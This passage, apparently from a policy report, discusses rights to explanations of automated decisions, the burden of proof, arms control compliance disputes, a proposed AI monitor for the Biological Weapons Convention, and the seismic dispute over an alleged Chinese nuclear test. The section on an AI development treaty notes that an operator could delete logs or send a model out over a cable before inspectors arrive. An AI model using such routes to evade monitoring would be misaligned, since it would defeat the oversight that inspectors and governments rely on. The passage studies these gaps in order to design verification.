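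Organisations could avoid Article 22 if a computer produced a score and a person formally made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA replied that the details were a trade secret and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

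A second judgment, in February 2025, dealt with what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer sees.

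Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and public benefits, when the decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also covers partly automated decisions, but applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

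Recent amendments have changed the timing of the rules more than their content. The July 2026 changes to the AI Act postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027. The Commission's proposal for those changes did not alter Article 86, but people may find the right it grants hard to use until the postponed rules apply. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. That proposal keeps the rights to obtain human review and to contest the result.

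Amato's case is a useful test of these rights, although EU law did not apply to her. Article 86 probably wouldn't have helped, because dividing a salary by 366 is not AI. Article 22 doesn't require AI, and under the SCHUFA judgment it might have covered her case even though an officer was involved. An explanation of the kind the court described would have been short, and anybody with an irregular job could have spotted the error in it: "We assumed that you earned A$949.05 every fortnight. If we had used the income you reported, you would owe nothing."

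But the accused still has to use the right to contest a decision, and Amato didn't know there was anything to contest. The GDPR also protects only people, so an importing company or a government would need equivalent rights in a trade law or treaty.

### Where to put the burden

The party that can get the evidence most easily should normally have to produce it. In Amato's case that was the department, which could compel an employer to answer, while she would have had to find payslips from six years earlier. For goods made in Xinjiang it is the importer, which chooses its suppliers and can make records a condition of purchase, while American inspectors can't enter a factory there.

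A rule can require people to produce evidence without making them lose if the evidence doesn't exist. Australia's ombudsman found it "entirely reasonable and appropriate" to ask welfare recipients about discrepancies. The harm came less from asking than from treating a missing answer as proof. A farmer who has to show that land under trees was already a farm may also have no papers. If the farmer has supplied what anyone could reasonably expect, the monitoring body should have to prove the rest.

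The burden of proof should also depend on who can bear a mistake. A government that fails to recover A$3,000 can spread the loss over millions of taxpayers, but a former student may need the money for rent. A large importer can find another supplier or raise its prices, while a small one may not survive losing a $210,000 shipment. However, if customs mistakenly lets in goods made by forced labour, the harm falls on workers who have no say in the proceedings. This is a serious argument for the American presumption, but it doesn't apply to Robodebt, where a missed overpayment cost the government only money.

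Finally, the more reversible the consequence, the weaker the evidence that can justify it. In the formula, a reversible consequence has a small *L*, so a lower probability of a violation is enough. Customs can hold a container of steel for a month with limited damage, but the same delay would ruin a container of fruit. An agency can pay a withheld tax refund with interest, but it can't undo an eviction. An alarm may therefore justify a question or a short pause, while a fraud finding or a seizure should require the monitoring body to prove its case.

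Silence should count against someone only if the monitoring body can show that they received the accusation and could have answered it. When a deadline passes without a reply, the case should go by default to an officer with the power to obtain the missing records, which would have taken two weeks in Amato's case.

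## Raising and contesting a finding between states

Unlike Deanna Amato, who could sue the Australian government, states in a treaty dispute usually have no court that must hear their case. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and arms control treaties rarely require that. These treaties rely instead on a series of diplomatic procedures, most of which work only if the accused state cooperates.

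### The usual steps

A government normally starts with a private question and moves to more public or intrusive steps if the answer doesn't satisfy it. The table gives the usual order, though few treaties offer every step and governments sometimes skip some.

| Step | Who may start it | What the accused may refuse | How it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private clarification | Any party | Under most treaties, even a reply | In 2021, 45 states asked Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own |
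| Formal consultation | Any party | To accept any conclusion | Russia called a meeting in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the members could not agree whether it had a case |
| Joint commission | Either party to a two-state treaty | To agree, since decisions need both sides | The commission for a US–Russian missile treaty did not meet between 2003 and 2016 |
| Technical exchange | Both parties together | The measurement that would settle the question | Russia put a disputed missile on display in 2019, and the United States stayed away |
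| Challenge inspection | Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention | Access to unrelated secrets, but not the inspection itself | Nobody has ever requested one |
| Vote by a governing body | Members of that body | In practice, to do what the vote demands | Members of the chemical treaty suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but its declaration of its weapons still had gaps when its government fell in 2024 |
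| Referral to the Security Council | Depends on the treaty | Nothing, if the Council orders it to cooperate, but a permanent member can veto the order | In 2017 Russia vetoed more time for a team investigating chemical attacks in Syria |

The Navalny exchange took place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is unusual in giving a state ten days to answer a question about its compliance. Russia answered in time, as the rule requires, but the 45 states learned very little from its answer.

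### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

The same convention has the strongest inspection right in arms control. Any member can ask for an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not. Its Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of the Council's members vote to do so within 12 hours, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty requires a vote in favour before an inspection can go ahead. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site. The state may cover equipment or limit the team to rooms chosen at random, but it must then try to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation.

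No member has used this right since the treaty took effect in 1997. An accuser would have to name a site, which might reveal how it learned of the site. The accused could use the 108 hours to clean up, then claim innocence if the inspectors found nothing. After nearly thirty years without a request, the first one would also look like a serious escalation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that states hold back when the suspect has a great power as its patron.

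Syria is strong evidence that deterrence does not explain the lack of requests for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Other governments wanted to know what had happened, but they used special missions that relied on Syria's consent or on evidence from outside the country.

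### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It still allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land, and to test a land-based missile from a mobile launcher if the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. In November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had carried out both kinds of test with the same missile, the 9M729. If so, Russia had a mobile missile that could fly much further than the treaty allowed.

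Each test looked legal by itself, so the United States had to show that the same missile had flown in both. It did not publish the data that would show this, presumably because they would reveal what its sensors could detect. It had raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014, but did not name the missile in public until late 2017. Until then, Russia said it didn't know which missile the United States meant. The United States says it had given Russia the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. After the United States publicly named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but denied that it broke the range limit.

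The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. Russia also made accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow, and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies did not attend. Their absence was reasonable, because observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at its canister. Measuring the fuel tank might have helped, but the treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

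NATO governments had backed the accusation by then, and the Netherlands said its own intelligence confirmed it. Secret evidence can apparently persuade allies who already trust the accuser, but here it gave Russia nothing specific to rebut and outsiders no way to judge the accusation. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and another Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, the Americans were right about the range, but the proof came six years after the treaty ended.

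### Who sends the inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements, which two teams analysed during a research sprint in April 2026. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties themselves run 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements (95%), but only 53% of those in multilateral agreements. Bodies created by the treaty run 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside organisations run the remaining 21%.

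This is probably because two states can inspect each other, but a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They report that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties, so an automated monitor would probably suit an institution best. In contrast, all ten clauses that protect a state's own satellites and sensors from interference are in bilateral treaties.

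Institutional bodies also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data. Chennery and colleagues conclude from this that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. That may be true, but the numbers are small, and multilateral treaties could simply be more likely to contain both challenge rights and institutions.

The dataset has other limits. It ends in 2015, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties in it instead of 31. Several of the 99 mechanisms can come from one treaty, so they are not independent choices. The dataset counts rights on paper, so a mechanism that nobody has ever used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week. It also leaves out negotiations that failed because the states could not agree on an inspector, since it lists only agreements.

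### An AI monitor for biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the United States would lead the work. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no agreed way to check whether its members comply.

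Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is hard to verify, partly because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of its daily reports from the treaty's meetings, explains the convention's central rule, the "general purpose criterion", which prohibits any relevant material unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This lets the treaty cover pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. But inspectors who found anthrax in a freezer would still have to establish why it was there. Laboratories can also remove traces quickly, and companies worry about their trade secrets.

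The other reason is political. Governments spent years negotiating a binding verification protocol, and the United States refused to support the result in 2001. It resisted such proposals for more than two decades afterwards, so Trump's announcement surprised people who follow the treaty.

#### What Articles V and VI allow

Two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention deal with suspected violations. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach can complain to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", according to the treaty text on Likumi.lv, Latvia's online collection of laws. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that members also promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

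Russia used both Article V and Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that the Article V meeting in September ended without consensus on whether the allegations had merit. On 24 October Russia made the first complaint ever under Article VI. It argued that the two countries had not provided the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), and proposed a commission that would report by 30 November. Lederer's *UN Security Council rejects Russian call for biological weapons probe* reports that only Russia and China voted for the proposal, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained.

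The allegations were widely regarded as unfounded, so the outcome was probably right, but the procedure is poor. The accuser and one of the accused both voted, and either could have vetoed an investigation that had enough support. A well-founded complaint against Russia or the United States would fail in the same way. Russia's main argument also shifted the burden of proof by treating an unsatisfactory answer as grounds for an investigation.

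#### How an AI-raised concern might proceed

The United States has not explained how its system would work, but Georgetown Security Studies Review sets out a version that would fit the existing treaty. Software would compare the reports that members voluntarily submit each year with public information such as budgets, purchases, patents and scientific papers. It might flag a sharp change in procurement, or a laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing. A human analyst would review the flag, and any remaining concern would go through four steps:

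1. The state receives notice of the concern.
2. It receives the reasons.
3. It has a set period to reply in writing.
4. If questions remain, the members use Article V consultations.

Suppose a government laboratory published ten papers a year on plague bacteria, then published none for two years while its equipment budget doubled. The notice would list the papers and the purchases. The government might reply that the laboratory had moved to vaccine work under a confidential contract, and offer to show the contract to a few other members. The software would have greatly reduced the reading involved, but people would still have to judge whether the explanation was true.

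This procedure is sensible and much fairer than making the first accusation in the Security Council, but it needs a few additions. The *Review* does not specify the length of the reply period or what happens if the state stays silent. Article V requires consultation but produces no binding judgement, so a state that gave a bad answer at step three could repeat it at step four.

The *Review* proposes a voluntary one-year pilot using only reports and public data. It would judge the pilot by the completeness of the reports, the number of clarifying exchanges and how they ended, the breadth of participation, and users' views on burden and fairness. None of these measures accuracy, and without some known cases the members would not learn how many flags were false or how many programmes the system missed. They could plant procurement records for a fictional laboratory and see whether the system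 flagged them.

#### Objections and replies

One objection is that few reports are public. In 2025, 113 members submitted reports, but 74 of them restricted access, so the public could read only 39. More than 70 other members submitted nothing. A system that used only public reports would mostly find inconsistencies in the states that had published the most, and those states could avoid the attention by restricting their next report. The *Review* suggests paying for translation and small grants to help poorer countries report. That would reduce the number of missing reports, but it wouldn't persuade a government that has chosen secrecy to publish. A system run inside the treaty's support office might have access to more reports, if the states that submitted them agreed.

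States are unlikely to accept an unexplained judgement from a "black box". Supporters reply that the system would produce leads with reasons and caveats, and leave the verdict to governments. The pilot would publish summaries but no code or models. A government can explain a purchase without knowing how the software found it, so the summaries could be enough for an accused state to answer a particular flag, but they would not show whether the software searched every country equally thoroughly. Someone could also plant false documents to make a rival look guilty, which is one reason the *Review* recommends that testers regularly try to fool the system.

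The hardest objection to answer is about control, because many governments would resist a system that ran in the United States or belonged to one American company. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argues that AI won't solve verification by itself, but that treaty members should treat Trump's speech as a political opening. He notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". To keep the United States interested, he suggests that it export its AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and treaty reporting. This might well appeal to Trump, but it is also the feature that other countries would have most reason to distrust, because it would make them more dependent on American software.

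It is also unclear whether a plan exists. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a sceptic who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, points out that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. No background paper followed. In December 2025 the United States held a side event in Geneva, and its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the topics. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno described ways AI could help with annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification in his final paragraph but did not mention AI there. CBW Events (2025) took his attendance as a sign of high-level political attention but noted that many aspects remained unresolved.

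#### Where the talks stand

The proposal depends on slower negotiations about the treaty as a whole. A working group set up in 2022 is drafting recommendations for a review conference in 2027. By February 2026 its members had agreed that the conference should create a further group, open to all members, on compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted to limit discussion of verification to Articles I and II, which contain the basic ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty.

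In August the United States also questioned the wording on "legally-binding" measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This objection is substantive because some members think verification can't work without legal obligations. By the end of that session, negotiators had agreed on almost all the detailed text on verification. They had accepted 93.5% of the whole draft, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

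The talks may be further from success than that percentage suggests. The group works by consensus, and no member has to stand by the agreed parts if the whole document fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the remaining disputes include trade restrictions, which have divided the members for decades. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* dates the final session to 7 to 11 December 2026. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

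Even a deal would only create a group to discuss verification, and the AI system would be at most one item on its agenda. American policy on AI has also become less favourable to joint control. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He was talking about regulating AI, not using it in verification, but a verification system that everyone could trust would need international rules for its AI.

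### What an agreement on AI development would have to add

An agreement on AI would face the same problem of determining purpose, since the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. It would also have to adapt faster, because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the chemical treaty's 1997 procedures still largely hold, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The parties would need a standing technical body with the power to update definitions and tests without renegotiating the treaty. They would also need to pay its staff well. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

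Evidence could disappear quickly too. Article X of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone, requires a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. These searches would stop people from driving away with the chips, but an operator could still delete its records or send a model out over a cable. An AI agreement should therefore require the accused state to preserve its logs from the moment it receives notice, preferably with a copy already in sealed storage.

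The draft lets a majority of an executive council approve an inspection, so consensus is not needed. Both the accused state and the state requesting the inspection must approve the team, and the inspecting agency works with the parties to keep lists of approved inspectors. Those lists would have to be complete before any alarm, or the accused state could reject names until the 24 hours ran out. The article also gives the accused state no set time to reply before the council votes. If that state had to preserve the evidence first, a reply period of even a few hours would let it explain an innocent job.

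Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation. This could solve the problem that has left the chemical treaty's inspections unused, but it would also turn false alarms into inspections. Suppose a country has 100 compliant data centres, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm every day, the rate Kimpson and colleagues aimed for with their power meter. The country would get about 36 false alarms a year, while the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. An alarm should therefore automatically trigger a request for records, and an inspection should follow only if the records don't explain the alarm or don't arrive.

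The agreement should also specify which evidence can support a finding. If both governments receive the same readings from the same meters, the accuser can make its case without revealing intelligence sources such as satellites or spies. The United States was unwilling to reveal such sources in its dispute with Russia over the 9M729 missile. A government could still request an inspection based on secret intelligence, but the finding should rest on what the inspectors and the shared instruments record.

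The two Uppsala teams disagree about who should inspect AI laboratories. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral oversight while preparing an international inspectorate, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral arrangements will be insufficient and want a new organisation. The data cover what states accepted for other technologies, so they don't show which team is right. A first agreement between the United States and China would probably be bilateral, which would leave no third party to settle a disputed finding. The two governments could at least let a small panel from other countries publish what the shared evidence showed, even if they still judged compliance themselves.

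## When the data cannot settle it: disputes over nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and gives the data to member states, which decide for themselves what caused an event. In February 2026 the United States cited a recording from one of these stations when it accused China of a secret test. Independent seismologists examined the same signal and could neither confirm nor rule out the charge.

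### How a tremor becomes an event

Seismic stations do most of the work of detecting underground tests. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how the CTBTO's data centre turns their recordings into a list of events:

1. For each station, software compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with its average over a longer one. If the ratio passes a threshold, the software records an arrival.
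2. A second program searches the globe for places and times that would explain arrivals at several stations. It works in three stages and produces an automatic list of events.
3. Analysts review the list, correct it and add events that the software missed.
4. The data centre issues the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

Only about 60% of the events in the bulletin start from the automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, sometimes by searching from scratch.

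Machine learning can help with the second step, which seismologists call association. The computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed NET-VISA, a program for the data centre. It learns from past bulletins how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how often the station's detections are only noise. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the arrivals. If a sensitive station nearby detected nothing, the program treats a supposed event as less likely.

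Many small tremors never reach the bulletin, which normally includes only events detected by at least three of the main stations. Kitov estimates that for the region around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4. The disputed tremor had a magnitude of 2.75. Wave size changes tenfold with each whole unit of magnitude, so the tremor's waves were about one-eighteenth as large as those of a magnitude 4 event.

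Kitov's method can find weaker seismic events by comparing new recordings with those of earlier events at nearly the same place. In earlier trials, analysts checking its results confirmed enough new events to enlarge the bulletin by 50% to 70%, but detecting more events doesn't show what caused them.

### Why states make the judgement

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement of any event to the member states and doesn't provide for the organisation to calculate an explosion's yield. The data centre can screen out events that look natural, but it doesn't declare the rest to be nuclear tests.

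Like the rule that let nuclear inspectors report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", the limit avoids confrontation and allows for missing information. The secretariat depends on member states to host its stations and pay for them, so it has reason to avoid confronting them. Those states may also have spy satellite images, intercepted conversations or air samples that it lacks. The drawback is that governments may still treat a cautious technical statement from the secretariat as a verdict, as China did in 2026.

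### The charge against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (DiNanno, 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State*). He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large underground cavity, where much of the energy compresses the air instead of shaking the rock.

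Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. A 2019 American report had expressed "concerns" about Lop Nur but did not allege a violation.

The CTBTO's head replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). Floyd said the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect tests with a yield of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

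China based its denial on the first part of that reply and ignored the second. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the charge was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement did not show that, because the United States alleged that China had deliberately made the test hard to detect. Li also accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

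On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, gave the details that others needed to check the claim. He said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

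Later that day Floyd said in a second statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and their cause could not be assessed with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation first reported nothing consistent with a test and then reported two events. He suggests it may have been in contact with the Americans. The differences between the two statements offer a simpler explanation. In the first, Floyd said the network could *detect* tests above 500 tonnes, but in the second he said it could *identify* them. A station can detect a tremor without anyone being able to identify its cause. The first statement also concerned reported tests in the hundreds of tonnes, and until Yeaw named the minute, outsiders had little reason to single out such a small signal.

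Kitov's results fit this explanation. The bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38 UTC, so the two smaller ones apparently never entered it. It would still have been better if Floyd had said on 6 February that the network could not rule out a smaller test.

### What independent analysts found

Explosions and earthquakes usually produce different seismic waves. Dengler (2026), in *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe*, explains that an explosion pushes outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves and very weak shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. An earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, and most of its energy goes into shear waves and surface waves. Dengler's introductory students could usually tell the two apart on an exam, but doing so is much harder for small events.

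NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, published its analysis on 19 February. According to Liang, it found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18, with compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. This pattern is consistent with an explosion, but NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce it too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. An earthquake sends out shear waves unevenly, and a single station may lie in a direction where they are weak. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

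Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the event was a "probable explosion", a more cautious phrase than he had used six days earlier. Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports his argument that the signals pointed to a single explosion, unlike typical mining blasts, which set off a series of charges in quick succession.

The second tremor could be a sign of an explosion, because an underground cavity can collapse shortly after one. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, writes that this is "precisely what happened". The CTBTO's coordinates make that less certain, because they put the two events about 59 kilometres apart and a collapse should happen where the explosion did. The coordinates could be badly wrong, since NORSAR said the data could not fix the location tightly. If so, they also can't show that the event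 took place at the test site, as Rombach says it did. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, both locations were more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov did not know the exact time of the alleged test, so he reprocessed three days of the network's data, covering an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres. His software found 12 possible events on 21 June, 12 on 22 June and 6 on 23 June. Most were in places with a history of activity, and the times of day suggested that many came from mining. Analysts had not checked these events, and Kitov doesn't identify any of them as the disputed one. With about ten possible events a day, a small tremor somewhere in the region is weak evidence of a test by itself.

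Satellite images did little to settle whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or a test in a tunnel might have left nothing visible from above. Other analysts have seen new tunnels and drilling rigs in later images. One of them, Renny Babiarz, told Science in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that two recent shafts were "most likely" for nuclear tests. These later findings support the American claim about preparations more than the claim that China tested in 2020.

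### How large could the explosion have been?

If the event was an explosion, its apparent yield was small. NORSAR estimated it at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, according to Osugi. Yeaw put it at about 10 tonnes, assuming the device was packed tightly into hard rock. If the device was set off in a cavity, which muffles the signal, the true yield would have been larger, and estimates of how much larger vary widely. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, gives a factor of 70, the highest on record, for a cavity in salt and 20 to 40 for other rock. Kitov cites experiments in which long, tunnel-like cavities reduced the signal from chemical explosives by a factor of only 5 to 10. The table multiplies the apparent yields by these factors.

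| Setting | Reduction factor | True yield if it looked like 3 tonnes | If it looked like 10 tonnes | If it looked like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 | 15–30 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

The signal could therefore have come from an explosion of anywhere from 3 tonnes to about a kilotonne. Analysts disagree about which row is most relevant. Rodgers and Bermudez say Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

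Rombach takes the yield of 200 to 400 tonnes in the third row as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular because the yield was calculated by assuming that China hid a nuclear test in a cavity. Without that assumption, the shaking could have come from a few tonnes of chemical explosive, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science. Rombach concedes that the evidence is inconclusive.

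The best argument for believing the United States is that it probably knows more than it has published. Ford (2026), who used to hold DiNanno's job, makes this case in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* and finds the charge "highly credible". He argues that a seismometer couldn't have shown what yields China was planning, so officials must have had other intelligence. In 2020 he helped prepare a State Department report, drafted before 22 June, that expressed concern about Lop Nur and had a classified annex. The argument is reasonable, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. When Brumfiel's network, NPR, asked Yeaw whether there was additional intelligence, he declined to answer.

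### Data, inference and motive

The dispute combines several disagreements, and better seismology would help with only some of them.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Where were the tremors, and how strong? | Data | Recordings from closer stations |
| Was the cause an explosion or an earthquake? | Inference | Recordings from several directions |
| If it was an explosion, was it nuclear? | Inference | Radioactive gas or debris, or secret intelligence |
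| Was there a cavity? | Inference | A survey of the site |
| Does a very small chain reaction count as a test? | Meaning of the rule | A written definition |
| Why did the United States make the charge in 2026? | Motive | Records of its internal discussions |

China probably has the missing seismic data. Its earthquake agency runs a large network that is mostly closed to foreigners, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that scientists in China "surely have such data sets". If several Chinese stations recorded strong shear waves at 09:18, the case for an explosion would be much weaker. Releasing such data would be an easy way for China to clear itself, so its failure to do so counts slightly against it. Yeaw also says China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its own test site. This refusal is even weaker evidence, since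 China may be protecting other secrets at the site.

The United States could publish more as well. Science lists evidence that might reveal a small test, including intercepted conversations and radioactive particles collected by American aircraft. The US government has not said whether it has any such evidence for June 2020.

The disagreement over definitions could continue even with better data. Liang writes that all the negotiators understood the treaty to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that it is hard in practice to separate permitted experiments from banned ones. A Chinese official could therefore deny a "test" while knowing about an experiment that the United States would call one, though nobody has shown that this happened.

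China's complaint about the American motive has some basis. DiNanno made the charge while explaining President Trump's October 2025 order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* considers whether the accusation was meant to press Beijing to join arms control talks or to prepare the public for American tests. Ford had recommended small American tests before the charge became public. However, the charge could be true even if the United States wanted a pretext. China also has a motive to test, since it has conducted only 45 announced tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

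On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test. The results may show what a decoupled test looks like on a seismometer, but their value for the Chinese case will depend on how similar the rock at the US site is to the rock at Lop Nur.

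### The inspection nobody can request

Under the treaty, the United States could ask China for clarification and then request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve. Inspectors could measure gravity and electrical resistance at the surface to look for hidden cavities, and use seismometers to look for damaged rock. They could also test for radioactive gases and, with the council's approval, drill for debris. Radioactive debris from a recent chain reaction would be much stronger evidence than any seismic recording.

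On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have not ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The accuser and the accused are both among these nine. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. Inspections might reduce that doubt, but they can't begin until the Senate approves the treaty.

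An inspection might not have settled this case anyway. The treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across, so a single search could not cover both reported locations. Argon-37, a radioactive gas that inspectors would look for after an underground test, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. Almost none would be left from a test in 2020, although a cavity or longer-lived debris could still be there.

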